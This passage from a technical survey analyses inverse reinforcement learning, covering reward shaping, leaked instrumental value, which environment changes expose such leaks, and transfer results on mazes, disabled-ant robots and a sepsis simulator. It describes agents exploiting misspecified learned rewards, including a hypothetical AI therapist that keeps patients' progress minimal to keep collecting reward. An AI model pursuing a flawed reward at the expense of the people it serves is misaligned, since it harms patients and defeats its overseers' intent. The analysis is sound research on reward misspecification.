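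Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, such as the moving floor, any added reward that doesn't have the potential form may change the best behaviour.

Whether an advantage function is just as safe in a new house depends on which inputs the recovered reward takes, even though without randomness it is only the true reward shaped with the old values. Suppose a builder blocks the old path with a wall four steps from the chair, where the old value was about 0.66, and leaves another way round. The agent stays there pressing against the wall instead of taking the other route.

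If the reward depends on the state, the action and the next state, the agent loses (1 − γ) times 0.66, or about 0.07, on each step that it fails to move, as with any other potential. But if the reward depends only on the state and action, it is the same whether or not the move succeeds. Stepping east was the best action on that tile in the old house, so it still gives 0, and stepping sideways to go round the wall gives less than 0. Even the final step onto the chair gives only 0, because it too was the best available action. The agent therefore can't get more reward than it gets by walking up to the wall and pressing against it for ever.

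This follows from a theorem in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023). If the highest reward available in every state is 0, the most an agent can earn in total is 0, and it earns that by always taking an action with the highest immediate reward. The proof doesn't use the dynamics, so it holds in every floor plan with the same tiles and actions. The agent is therefore guaranteed to behave well in the original house and to fail behind the new wall. Fu and colleagues give the general form of the argument.

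An advantage learned from data won't be exactly right, and small errors can bring back the doorway problem. Knox and colleagues point out that adding a constant to the learned function doesn't change how well it fits people's preferences, so the data can't determine whether the best action in a state gets 0 or slightly more. If the rewards around some loop add up to a positive number, an undiscounted agent will go round it forever. They compared agents that treated the learned function as a reward with agents that took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two kinds of agent performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs on small grid tasks, and in 73 of those, the sign of the best loop's total reward predicted which would do better.

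### When the task never ends

In the corridor, reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent gives up all further doorway reward. One remedy is to send the agent back to the start each time it gets there, so it can pass through the doorway again. Knox and Stone tried this in a grid world, with people again supplying the rewards. Success no longer fell as γ rose, except at γ = 1.

Whether the remedy works depends on how long the agent takes to get back to the instrumental goal after leaving it. Marklund and colleagues construct an endless, three-state task in which the remedy fails. In the common state the reward is 0, and each attempt to move on succeeds with probability ε. Success takes the agent to the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1 and the agent can either stay or move. Moving takes it to the terminal goal, where the reward is M, and it then returns to the common state. The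 agent's score is its average reward per step.

The best policy is to always move. With M = 20, it averages a reward of about 1.12 per step if ε is 1/15, and about 0.19 if ε is 0.01, in which case the agent spends 100 steps of each round in the common state. The worst policy stays at the instrumental goal and averages −1.

Now suppose the recovered reward is right about the common state and the terminal goal but gives b at the instrumental goal. A full round takes 1/ε + 2 steps on average and collects 20 + b. Staying collects b at every step, and it wins when

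b > 20ε/(1 + ε).

The threshold is 1.25 at ε = 1/15 and 0.198 at ε = 0.01. Marklund and colleagues' illustration uses a reward of M/20, which is 1 here, so it exceeds the threshold at ε = 0.01 but not at ε = 1/15. As ε shrinks, the threshold goes to zero however patient the agent is, because the terminal goal takes longer to reach again.

Their Theorem 1 uses β for the degree to which the recovered reward mixes value into reward. For any minimum β above zero, every policy that is optimal under the recovered reward averages −1 if M is large enough and ε small enough. The proof takes ε below β/3 and M above 9/β², so for β = 0.1 it requires a terminal goal worth more than 900. Those bounds are looser than necessary. With M = 20 in the exact inequality, a β of about 0.13 is enough at ε = 1/15, and about 0.06 is enough at ε = 0.01. Such a small β is enough because the instrumental goal has nearly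 as much value as the terminal one. At ε = 0.01 its value is 18.6 higher than the common state's, and 6 per cent of that outweighs the true reward of −1.

Theorem 3 covers rewards learned from the one-step comparisons described earlier, from which the method recovers the value function itself. The agent then averages −1 for every ε between 0 and 1, if M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). At ε = 0.01, M must exceed about 1.01. Since reaching the terminal goal lowers the agent's reward by 1, this includes nearly every version of the task worth doing. But the theorem assumes unlimited data and a person whose choices follow the true values exactly.

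Marklund and colleagues expect the same failure wherever an agent can't often visit some high-reward states but can often visit some high-value states whose true reward is well below average. The corridor is one example, since the agent can reach its goal only once. Another is their hypothetical AI therapist, which treats patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder by asking them to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. If the therapist's learned reward is high for short abstentions and cured patients leave, it gets the most reward by never asking for more than a minute. They also cite an agent that stayed at the top of a ladder in an Atari game.

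They have not proved that the two properties are sufficient. Theorem 1 applies only to the three-state example, and they leave a general version to future work. The therapist and the game intuitively fit the pattern, but nobody has calculated a β for either.

### Does rewarding the means merely guide the agent?

Marklund and colleagues reject the more relaxed view that a reward for the means is a form of shaping. On that view, the reward encourages the agent to pass through the states a person would pass through, and so to complete the task as a person would.

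There is good evidence for this as long as the environment stays the same. Knox and colleagues show that treating an exact advantage function as a reward preserves the best policies. In their grid tasks, agents also learned faster from it than from the true reward. They conclude that mistaking the advantage function for a reward is "not particularly harmful" once one pitfall, the arbitrary constant, is dealt with. They deal with it by adding data on what happens after an episode ends, which moves the best score in each state closer to 0, though not exactly to 0.

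The disagreement with Marklund and colleagues is partly about which function leaks. An advantage subtracts the value of the state the agent is leaving, so it penalizes waiting at a valuable state. The value function has no such penalty, so an agent rewarded with it does best by finding a valuable state and staying there. In the three-state example, an agent trained on the value function always stops at the instrumental goal. A person with the goals in that example would never stop there, because it is the one state they dislike, so it is wrong to describe the reward as guidance.

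The relaxed view is right about leaks below the threshold and about means that the agent can use only once on its way, provided the person's route stays open. Knox and Stone tested what happens when the route closes, using the endless version of their grid world. They took agents that people had taught to reach the goal, blocked the best path, and set the reward for the two moves into the blocked cell to 0. At γ = 0.99, 9 of 19 agents still reached the goal within 100 steps, compared with 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. Some of the people's rewards evidently contained information about the goal as well as the route, but most of the agents could not finish the task once the route was closed.

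## Which changes of environment can expose a leak, and which hide it?

Whether a retrained agent goes wrong depends on both the size of the leak and the change the experimenter makes. A change exposes a leak if the retrained agent does badly under the true reward. It hides the leak if the agent does well but would have done badly after a different change. Some leaks are harmless under a whole class of changes, so testing with those changes finds nothing. Which changes expose a leak depends largely on whether the recovered reward takes the action, the next state or only the current state as its input.

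### Actions that lead somewhere new

A reward that depends on the state and the action can encode the old floor plan. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) assume that the expert varies its actions as the maximum causal entropy model predicts. They show that for any value function, exactly one reward r̂(s, a) explains the expert's behaviour and has that value function. In a house with 50 tiles and five actions, such a reward has 250 entries. The expert's action probabilities place 200 independent constraints on them, which leaves the method one free number per tile.

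Each of these rewards is tied to the old dynamics. Without randomness, the shaped ones have the form

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s),

where T(s, a) is the tile that action a used to lead to. If a builder changes where the action leads, the reward still pays for the old destination.

Fu and colleagues give a small example. An agent at S can take action a to reach A or action b to reach B, and from either place it returns to S. Returning from A gives a reward of 1 and returning from B gives −1, so the best policy is to take a every time. The best policy stays the same if each reward is moved one step earlier, so that taking a gives 1, taking b gives −1 and the return trips give 0. But if the two actions then swap destinations, an agent trained on the rearranged reward still takes a, which now leads to B, and receives a true reward of −1 every round.

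The rearranged reward is potential shaping with a potential of 1 at A, −1 at B and 0 at S. It fails only because it is stored by action. If it depended on the state the agent reached, taking a would give −1 after the swap, and the agent would switch to b.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards agree on every choice between probability distributions over paths from the same state exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and a positive scale factor. So if the discount factor stays the same, no change of layout or dynamics can expose shaping that uses the real next state, and the retrained agent rightly passes the test.

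This conflicts with the wording of Theorem 5.2 of Fu and colleagues, who state that a reward r̂(s, a, s′) that gives the right behaviour under all dynamics must be a function of the state alone. But r(s) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) gives the right behaviour under all dynamics, and it depends on s′. Their proof is the three-state example, in which they assume that the reward is stored by action. The theorem does hold for rewards that depend only on the state and the action. If every action in some state leads to the same next state, a true reward that depends only on the state gives the agent no reason to prefer one action, whereas a learned reward that differs between actions does.

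Giving a network the next state as an input does not ensure that it learns the shaping formula. In the old house, stepping east from a given tile always led to the same neighbour, so the network can fit the demonstrations equally well by basing its reward on the action or on the neighbour. The demonstrations also don't constrain the reward it gives to a combination of action and next state that never occurred, such as trying to step east but staying on the same tile.

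Skalse and Abate call this freedom S′-redistribution. It preserves only the average reward for each action, and their impossibility result depends on it. Their Theorem 52 shows that if the new dynamics differ from the old ones at all, a reward learned from the expert's behaviour is not guaranteed to have the right best policies. By Theorem 53, two rewards can fit the old behaviour exactly but rank policies in opposite orders under the new dynamics, even if the dynamics differ in only one state.

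Their example is a slippery grid that wraps around at the edges. A step to the right lands the agent directly to the right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right, with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. Suppose the first reward gives 3 for landing directly to the right, −3 for landing directly to the left and 0 otherwise. The second gives −1 for landing directly to the right, 2 for landing on either diagonal on the right, the opposite amounts on the left and 0 otherwise. Both average 1 for a step to the right, −1 for a step to the left and 0 for a step up or down, so they are indistinguishable on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where the agent always lands where it aimed, an agent trained on the first reward heads right and one trained on the second heads left.

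Neither reward function assigns reward to a means to an end, so an agent can fail after a change of dynamics without any leak. The theorems also describe the worst case among all functions of state, action and next state. Villin and colleagues describe a less absolute limit, in which a reward transfers only to dynamics whose "identifiable subspace" overlaps enough with that of the original. A method that allows only state-only rewards rules out redistribution from the start, because the reward at the moment of leaving a tile is the same wherever the agent arrives.

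### A bonus attached to a place

Theorem 5.1 of Fu and colleagues is the main argument for state-only rewards. Suppose the true reward depends only on the state, and a method returns another state-only reward that produces the same behaviour in the original environment, down to how often the expert makes each mistake. If the environment also satisfies a condition called decomposability, the recovered reward equals the true one plus a constant. It then gives the right behaviour under all dynamics. (The constant is harmless as long as the agent cannot change how long the episode lasts.)

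The proof starts from the fact that two rewards with the same behaviour differ by shaping, so for some function f,

r̂(s) − r(s) = γf(s′) − f(s).

The left side does not depend on the action, so every action available in s must lead to a state with the same f. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either in one step, and decomposability, described earlier, requires that chains of these links connect all states. Linked states have the same f, so under decomposability f is the same everywhere and the rewards differ by a constant.

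A corridor of forced moves violates the condition. If the moving floor in the corridor carries the walker from the start to the doorway and then to the goal, each tile has only one possible successor, so no two tiles are linked and f can take any values. A bonus of b in the doorway corresponds to f = −b there, −γb at the start and 0 at the goal. Every value of b fits the demonstrations, and a state-only method can return any of them.

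Now suppose the walker can wait in the doorway while the experimenter records the expert. The doorway can then lead to itself or to the goal, which links the two, so f must be the same at both and b must be 0. The evidence comes from the expert's mistakes, when it waits instead of moving on. With γ = 0.9, a goal worth 10 and a Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 1, the expert moves on about 71% of the time. If the true doorway reward were 0.5, it would move on only about 61% of the time, and a method with enough data would detect the difference. A perfect expert never waits in either case, so its behaviour shows only that b is at most a tenth of the goal's reward.

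The starting tile remains unlinked because the walker can never return to it. Cao and colleagues point out that adding any constant to the reward of such a state doesn't affect any decision. If the new environment lets the walker turn back, the start may give it more reward than the goal.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call decomposability overly restrictive and hard to verify. It is hard to verify, but it cannot be relaxed in an environment without randomness. If the states fall into two unlinked groups, all the actions in any one state lead into the same group, so setting f to 1 in one group and 0 in the other gives a state-only bonus that changes no decision. Cao and colleagues describe a case that fits a walker on a chessboard floor who must step to a neighbouring tile every turn, so that black tiles always lead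 to white ones and white to black. Adding c to the black tiles and subtracting c/γ from the white ones leaves behaviour unchanged until a new environment lets the walker stand still on black.

Zhang and colleagues propose a different test. It requires P − I to have rank one less than the number of states, where P is the matrix of the expert's transition probabilities between states. Roughly, this means that the expert's movements do not settle into separate parts of the environment. They prove that large random matrices almost always pass. But a closed loop of forced moves also passes, even though every reward explains the behaviour there equally well. Their random matrices also let almost any state follow almost any other, whereas a walker can reach only neighbouring tiles. They extend the proof only to environments with a limited number of obstacles. Their result therefore gives little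 assurance about a doorway.

Theorem 5.1 can fail when transitions are random, although Fu and colleagues state it for dynamics in general. Suppose there are three rooms, X, Y and Z. In each room, one action leads to X or Y on a coin toss and another leads to Z, so all three rooms are linked. A recovered reward that gives 1 too little in X and 1 too much in Y still predicts the same behaviour, because the errors average out. If the builder replaces the coin toss with a door to Y, the new agent will go there for the extra reward. The proof misses this case because it requires all possible next states to have equal potentials, when only the average potential after each action needs to be equal.

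*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes AIRL's separation of reward from value as approximate when moves between states are random or the reward may depend on actions. It adds that economic applications rarely meet the conditions for exact separation, because people's payoffs usually depend on their actions. The warning also applies to IRL because the economists' model of choice and the maximum causal entropy model lead to the same behaviour under standard assumptions, as Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*.

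If a state-only bonus gets into the recovered reward, the best way to expose it is to let the agent keep collecting it, as switching off the moving floor does. An advantage stored by state and action also fails when the floor is off, but in a different way. Where the floor forced every move, every action had an advantage of 0, so the reward gives the new agent no reason to leave the doorway.

In the two-room house, where the walker can already stand still, the layout matters through the distance from the doorway to the chair. When the chair is three steps away and γ = 0.9, the walker waits in the doorway only if the bonus there exceeds 0.081R, so a bonus of 0.05R goes undetected. If a new wall lengthens the route to eight steps, the threshold falls to about 0.048R and the walker stays in the doorway. A shortcut that brings the chair within one step raises the threshold to 0.1R and hides the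 bonus more securely. Bricking up the doorway hides the bonus completely, because the walker can no longer stand there, but it would expose an advantage stored by action, because the walker would walk into the new wall.

### A new starting point

In theory, moving the agent's starting point cannot expose a leak, even if the agent now starts beyond the doorway and has no use for it. Skalse and Abate prove that if two rewards rank all policies in the same order from one starting point, they do so from every starting point, provided the original start can lead to every state. Only shaping, redistribution and a change of scale preserve the order, and none of these depends on where the agent starts.

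A leak therefore stays hidden if it doesn't change this ranking in the original environment. In the corridor of forced moves, for example, the floor carries a walker from the doorway to the goal whatever the bonus.

In practice, start-state tests can still fail, because the theory assumes that the method has the expert's behaviour in every state, which real demonstrations do not provide. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for a fixed start and fixed dynamics, the expert's behaviour determines the reward only up to potential shaping and changes in states the expert never visits. A short record may also omit states the expert could reach.

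Suppose the expert's route passes a tile two steps from the chair and two steps from an unvisited corner. The corner is four steps from the chair. The recovered reward gives 1 for the chair but wrongly gives 0.09 for each step in the corner. With γ = 0.9, staying in the corner forever is worth 0.9, so an agent on the expert's route prefers the chair. An agent that starts in the corner stays there, because walking to the chair is worth only about 0.75.

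This agent loiters in the corner because the demonstrations contained no evidence about it, not because the corner ever helped anyone reach the chair. A failure after changing the starting position therefore points to gaps in the demonstrations more than to a leak, unless the agent loiters at a place the expert used on its way to the goal.

Changing where the walker starts can also hide a leak. If a poor fit leaves a reward of 0.1 in the doorway, a walker arriving from the west stops there, because waiting is worth 1 and walking on is worth 0.83. But a walker that starts next to the chair sits down at once, because from there the chair is worth 0.9 and going back to wait in the doorway is worth only 0.81.

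### A more patient or less patient agent

Changing the new agent's discount factor doesn't change the house, but it can make harmless shaping harmful. As explained earlier, if the shaping formula uses γ₁ and the agent discounts by γ₂, the agent is left with a direct reward of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) for arriving in s′.

Skalse and Abate generalise this in Theorem 54. If the two discount factors differ, and the agent's actions affect where it goes next in at least one state, a reward learned from the expert's behaviour may have the wrong optimal policies. By Theorem 55, two rewards that fit the behaviour equally well can again rank policies in opposite orders, so the true reward cannot be close to both.

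In the two-room house, suppose the doorway has a potential of 1, the same as the chair's reward, and the formula uses a discount factor of 0.9. Each step of waiting in the doorway then gives a reward of −0.1, and stepping out gives −1. An agent with γ = 0.5 waits, because waiting for ever gives it a total of −0.2, while leaving for the chair, three steps away, gives −1 + 0.125 = −0.875. An agent with γ = 0.99 leaves, because waiting for ever would give it −10. A negative potential has the reverse effect. At −0.11, the agent with γ = 0.99 waits, because waiting gives it 1.10 and leaving gives it 1.08.

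The old value function, V*, is an exception, and it matters because it is the potential that a leak would supply. Without randomness, shaping with V* makes the reward equal to the advantage, so an agent in the same house still earns most by repeating the expert's choices, whatever its own discount factor. With the stool from the earlier example in the room, even a very impatient agent would walk past it to the distant chair. The experimenter would notice the leak only if they had expected the impatient agent to choose differently. A bonus on the doorway itself is easier to catch by changing the discount factor, since a more patient agent needs a smaller bonus to make waiting worthwhile.

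Theorem 55 concerns the worst reward that fits, and the typical one may be better. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* reports a toy task with demonstrations from two experts. For every pair of discount factors the researchers assumed, exactly one reward, up to a constant, reproduced both experts' behaviour. When applied to new tasks, about 40 per cent of these rewards had errors above 0.5 on the researchers' measure. The researchers take this as evidence that a method needs to learn the discount factors correctly, though most of the rewards had smaller errors.

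### Changes and leaks compared

The table applies when moves are deterministic, the advantage is exact, and the bonus is too small to change the best policy in the original environment. In every row but the last, the new agent uses the same discount factor as the shaping formula.

| Change | Advantage stored by state and action | Shaping that uses the real next state | Bonus on a means, stored by state |
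|---|---|---|---|
| An action leads somewhere new | exposed | harmless | exposed if the agent can now keep collecting the bonus, otherwise hidden |
| A wall closes off the means | exposed | harmless | hidden |
| Waiting at the means becomes possible | exposed, since nothing rewards moving on | harmless | exposed if the bonus exceeds the threshold for waiting |
| A new wall lengthens the route from the means to the goal | exposed if the wall blocks an old best move | harmless | exposed once the threshold falls below the bonus |
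| The agent starts somewhere else | hidden | harmless | hidden |
| The agent has a new discount factor | hidden, since the agent repeats the expert's choices | exposed if the potential is large enough, but hidden if it is the old value function | exposed if the agent is patient enough |

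## What have transfer experiments with IRL rewards found?

Experiments have largely confirmed that a reward defined over states and actions is likely to fail when the dynamics change. State-only rewards have usually done better, but on the most widely used test, agents trained on them scored less than half as much as an agent trained on the true reward. Fu and colleagues introduced that test in 2017, and most later researchers have used it or a similar one.

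### The first tests

Their simplest experiment used the small random problems described earlier, with 16 states and four actions. After recovering a reward, they replaced all the transitions with a new random set and worked out the best policy for that reward. The state-only reward gave optimal behaviour. The state-action reward, which had turned out to be a shaped advantage, did only marginally better than random actions. This evidence is unusually clear because the researchers had already compared the recovered reward with the true one and knew what was wrong with it.

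Fu and colleagues compared AIRL with two other methods in the maze experiment, where the only way round the wall moved from the left side to the right. GAN-GCL is an older IRL method whose discriminator classifies whole trajectories instead of single steps. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) is an imitation method, and they ran its policy in the changed maze without retraining it.

Only agents trained on AIRL's state-only reward consistently reached the goal. Agents trained on the state-action rewards went back to the old path, which the wall now blocked. Over five runs, GAIL's old policy averaged −29.9 (higher is better). Agents trained on GAN-GCL's rewards averaged −40.2 with a state-action reward and −41.8 with a state-only one.

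We can learn little about leaks from the GAN-GCL scores. Both forms of its reward did about equally badly, so the form of the reward can't explain the failure. The method also did poorly in unchanged environments. On an ordinary simulated ant, its policy scored 460.6, against 1,537.9 for the expert.

In the ant experiment, the expert had four working legs and ran sideways. With the two front legs disabled, a new agent had to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs. GAIL's old policy scored −58.8, and agents trained on GAN-GCL's two rewards scored −44.8 and −43.4. AIRL's state-action reward also failed to get the ant moving forwards. Agents trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for agents trained on the true reward.

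The best recovered reward scored 185 points less than the true reward, or about 41 per cent as much. A leak could in principle explain the gap, because the expert was always sideways when it ran and a method might reward the sideways stance itself. But the retrained ant turned to face forwards, so any such reward was too small to keep it sideways.

### The disabled ant in later studies

Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the maze and ant experiments. On the ant, AIRL's state-only reward again achieved 41 per cent of the true reward's score. They offered a simpler explanation for the shortfall, which is that the true reward penalises large forces at the joints and a reward that depends only on the state can't. Without that penalty, the retrained ant moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over.

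If they are right, the shortfall comes from restricting the reward to states, which is supposed to keep the old dynamics out of it. Some of their other results support this. On an ant with four working legs, the policy that state-only AIRL trained while learning its reward scored only 29 per cent of the expert's total, so the method performed poorly even before a leg was disabled. Fu and colleagues had seen a similar shortfall on the running robot HalfCheetah, where AIRL's policy scored 1,839.8 with a state-action reward and 891.9 with a state-only one.

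Qureshi and colleagues proposed a method that keeps the action in the reward, yet it achieved 81 per cent of the true reward's score on the disabled ant. The method replaces AIRL's freely learned function h with empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next, and also trains the policy to seek states with high empowerment.

This result is hard to explain with the theory. If the discriminator had learned the expert's exact advantage, the reward would have to make up the difference between empowerment and the old value function, and it would store that difference by action. Such a reward should be prone to failing when the legs change. Training may have settled on something other than the exact advantage, or the difference may have been too small to matter on this robot. The retrained agents' reported scores fit either explanation.

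Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, tried the disabled ant with a method that adjusts a state-only reward until an agent trained on it visits each state about as often as the expert did. Its reward led to a score of 141.1, and an earlier maximum entropy method did about as well, at 145.5. They also ran AIRL but could not match its published score of 130.3, so they copied that figure from the original paper. (The figure they give for GAIL's old policy, −29.9, is its score in the maze. On the ant it scored −58.8.)

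| Study | Recovered reward | Score on the disabled ant | Score with the true reward | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | AIRL, state-only | 130.3 | 315.5 | 41% |
| Qureshi and colleagues | AIRL, state-only | 175.5 | 432.7 | 41% |
| Qureshi and colleagues | AIRL, state-action | 46.1 | 432.7 | 11% |
| Qureshi and colleagues | empowerment method, state-action | 348.4 | 432.7 | 81% |
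| Ni and colleagues | f-IRL, state-only | 141.1 | 315.5 | 45% |
| Ni and colleagues | maximum entropy IRL, state-only | 145.5 | 315.5 | 46% |

Ni and colleagues also report a score of 232.5, which would be 74 per cent, for the best single run of f-IRL with up to 50 demonstrations. But the AIRL score they list beside it is an average.

The last two shares in the table are probably too high. The true-reward score of 315.5 is identical to the one from 2017, when the researchers trained every agent with trust region policy optimisation. Ni and colleagues trained their agents with soft actor-critic (SAC), a later algorithm that reuses past experience. In *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arnob (2020) trained SAC on the true reward in the same disabled-ant environment and averaged 1,089 over ten runs. If the two studies used the same settings and episode length, agents trained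 on f-IRL's reward scored only about 13 per cent of what SAC agents scored when trained on the true reward.

Ni and colleagues froze f-IRL's rewards and trained new agents on four standard, unaltered robots. Those agents earned between 82 and 102 per cent of the expert's score, with the ant lowest. The fall from 82 per cent on the standard ant to 45 per cent or less on the disabled one suggests that something in the ant's reward suited four working legs better than two. However, the two ants were slightly different models, and the researchers used one demonstration for the standard ant and at least 16 for the disabled one.

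Arnob also adapted AIRL to work with SAC and tried to transfer its state-only reward. The transfer failed on the disabled ant. Arnob suggests that the altered body's proportions may have happened to suit the original algorithm. But SAC had learned to move the same body when trained on the true reward, so the body is unlikely to fully explain the failure.

The starting policy may also explain poor transfer. A strict retraining test discards the old agent, but Arnob kept training the old policy in the new environment and noted that a policy that has already mastered one task explores little. In the maze with the moved wall, this agent learned to reach the goal, but its performance varied widely between runs. Arnob then had a trained agent act for up to 100 steps before each episode, so that learning began from many different positions. With the same reward, performance improved and varied less,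 so poor exploration caused at least part of the trouble in the maze.

### Rewards that depend on the training policy

Luo and colleagues argued in 2022 that adversarial rewards can fail for a reason unrelated to the environment. As the policy improves during training, the discriminator is trained on fewer examples of clumsy behaviour and may lose the ability to recognise it. Neural networks often lose old skills while learning new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A new agent starts out clumsy, so the trained discriminator may give it misleading rewards from the first step.

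To check this, they trained GAIL on HalfCheetah and saved a copy of the discriminator every five rounds. They ran each copy on recorded runs, from the first attempts to the best, of a separate agent trained on the true reward. The early copies were better at identifying poor runs. The late copies tended to misclassify poor runs as the expert's and gave them more reward than good runs.

Their remedy was to average the rewards from all the saved discriminators and combine this with the compressed code described earlier, which holds as little information as possible about the next state. To test the combination, they drew 20 values for gravity, ranging from roughly half to nearly twice Earth's, and picked one at random for each episode of the new agent's training.

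They measured how often an agent's scores under the recovered reward and the true reward moved in the same direction from one update to the next. With a reward unrelated to the true one, this would happen about half the time. Across four simulated robots, it happened in 91 to 94 per cent of updates with the new method's reward, compared with 29 to 61 per cent with AIRL's state-only reward and 24 to 53 per cent with its state-action reward. Agents trained on the new method's reward performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, while agents trained on the other methods' rewards failed to learn the tasks.

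AIRL's state-only reward partly succeeded on the disabled ant but did badly when only gravity changed. Leaked instrumental value is not the obvious explanation, because GAIL's discriminator also failed to train fresh agents to the expert's level under normal gravity. This suggests that the reward was already faulty before any change to the environment.

One comparison by Luo and colleagues, on HalfCheetah, does isolate the effect of the old dynamics. They kept the averaging but removed the pressure to hide information about the next state. Fresh agents could still learn from the resulting reward under normal gravity, but they learned nothing under changed gravity. Forgetting would have harmed learning under both conditions, so the reward very probably contained something specific to the old dynamics. The learning curves don't show whether this was an advantage stored by action, which would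 count as leaked instrumental value, or some other dependence on how the robot used to move.

When the researchers changed joint damping as well as gravity, ants trained on the method's reward did much worse than GAIL's old policy did without retraining. They suspect that the ant's state and action have too many dimensions for the method to remove all information about the dynamics. They also set the compression strength separately for each robot, from 0.0003 to 1, and found that results on HalfCheetah were sensitive to it. An engineer who did not know the true reward would have no transfer score to guide that choice.

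### New starting points and several training environments

BC-IRL (Szot et al., 2023) tested learned rewards on new start and goal positions. It found that rewards from maximum entropy methods fitted the demonstrations too closely and gave little useful guidance elsewhere. The paper's method adjusts the reward so that an agent trained on it copies the demonstrations more accurately. In the harder tests, this more than doubled the success rate of the other methods. As explained earlier, failure from a new starting point usually reflects gaps in the demonstrations. Szot and colleagues explain the failures the same way, so their improvement, though useful to engineers, is not evidence about leaks.

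Later work has tried to fill such gaps with demonstrations from more than one environment. Gui and Doshi (2025), in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, argue that a method needs at least two related tasks to find the preferences those tasks share. They train one neural network to compress the states of every source environment into a common set of abstract states. A discriminator compares the expert's abstract states with the learner's, and the method assigns rewards only to abstract states.

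Their example again uses ants with disabled legs. The two source ants and the target ant each have a different pair disabled. The ants' legs move differently, but their torsos move in much the same way, so a reward based on the torso can carry over. They report that agents trained on their rewards consistently succeeded in new settings, both with standard simulated robots and in tasks where a robot assists a person.

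Adding environments can remove leaks that differ between them. Suppose the doorway is at the north end of the wall in one house and at the south end in another. A reward for standing at the north end no longer explains both experts' behavior, so a method is less likely to learn it. But a reward for standing in any doorway still explains both, and an abstract state that means "in a doorway" would make that reward easy to express.

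Gui and Doshi also use a definition of transferability that excludes the changes most likely to expose such a reward. Under this definition, a reward is transferable if the best behaviour in the target environment visits roughly the same abstract states, about as often, as the behaviour the reward produces in the source environment. If both source houses required the walker to use a doorway and the target house did not, the reward might not meet the definition, in which case their guarantee would not apply.

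### How errors in the reward reach the new task

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) analyzes what happens to errors in a recovered reward once an agent relies on it. The paper compares two ways of using expert data from one environment for control in another. The modular method recovers a reward, freezes it, and then solves the new task, much like the retraining test. The coupled method solves both problems together, so data from the new environment can influence the recovered reward. Because the coupled method doesn't freeze the reward, its success doesn't count as passing the retraining test.

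Let q₂ be the true value of each action in the new environment and q̂₂ the modular method's estimate. When the errors are small,

(I − γ₂P₂)(q̂₂ − q₂) ≈ D₁ − M₁ + D₂.

Here γ₂ is the new discount factor, and P₂ describes the moves that the best policy makes in the new environment. D₁ and D₂ are the effects of misjudging the old and new dynamics, respectively, and M₁ is the misfit that remains after the first stage has estimated the reward. The coupled method removes M₁ but not D₁ or D₂.

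Undoing the factor on the left gives the error in the values. This adds up each error over all later steps, with discounting. A small error in the reward for a state where the agent can stay therefore grows, just as the small doorway reward did in the earlier corridor example.

The researchers tested both methods in a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with 128 patient states and eight combinations of treatments. They changed how patients' conditions develop, the discount factor, and the incentive to vary actions. With 2,500 expert episodes from the old environment and 25,000 episodes from the new one, the coupled method reduced the average squared error in the estimated state values from 83.4 to 6.7. But regret, the amount by which the resulting policy fell short of the best one, fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. Most of the error in the values evidently had little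 effect on which treatment the policy chose.

A variant of the coupled method starts from the modular solution and learns a correction. It recovered a much less accurate reward than the modular method, with an average squared error of 18.6 instead of 5.6, yet its regret was also 0.168. An experimenter who saw only the policy's score could not have told that the reward was less accurate.

Many rewards explain the same behaviour, so the researchers pick one by fixing the average reward of a reference behaviour in every state. In the experiment, the reference was giving no treatment. This choice matters a great deal for leaks, but the results take it as given. The researchers say they study what happens after someone has made the choice, not how to resolve the ambiguity.

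A wrong choice can create a leak. Suppose the true reward depends only on how ill the patient is, but the method assumes that giving no treatment has a reward of 0 in every state. The only way to satisfy that assumption and still explain the doctor's behaviour is to shape the reward with Φ(s), the value of never treating a patient in state s under the old dynamics. The recovered reward then works out as

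r̂(s, a) = γ₁(E[Φ(s′) | s, a] − E[Φ(s′) | s, no treatment]),

where γ₁ is the old discount factor and both expectations use the old dynamics. Each treatment earns a reward for how much it used to improve the patient's prospects. If an antibiotic stops working in the new environment, an agent trained on this reward will still earn the old reward for giving it. More data from the old environment wouldn't help, because the error comes from the assumption. The theory in the paper also measures regret against whichever reward the assumption selects, so by that measure the agent would be doing well.

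### What the scores leave open

The evidence comes from a few simulated tasks. Four of these studies used the same disabled ant, and three used the same maze. Villin and colleagues choose new environments for what they might reveal about a reward, but researchers have more often reused changes from Fu and colleagues or altered a robot's physics. Leaks are also hard to identify in running tasks, because the robots earn reward for moving forwards throughout the run, which makes it hard to distinguish means from ends. The maze is more like the two-room house, because the gap beside the wall is useful only for getting to the goal.

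Even there, the change that Fu and colleagues made is a weak test for a reward attached to the gap. If the wall now covers the old gap completely, it hides such a reward, just as bricking up the doorway did. A bonus on the approach to the old gap might still hold the agent back. The change is much better at exposing a reward stored by action, and AIRL's state-action reward failed the test. Fu and colleagues' map of the state-only reward shows little shaping in the maze, which is stronger evidence that this reward had little or no leak.

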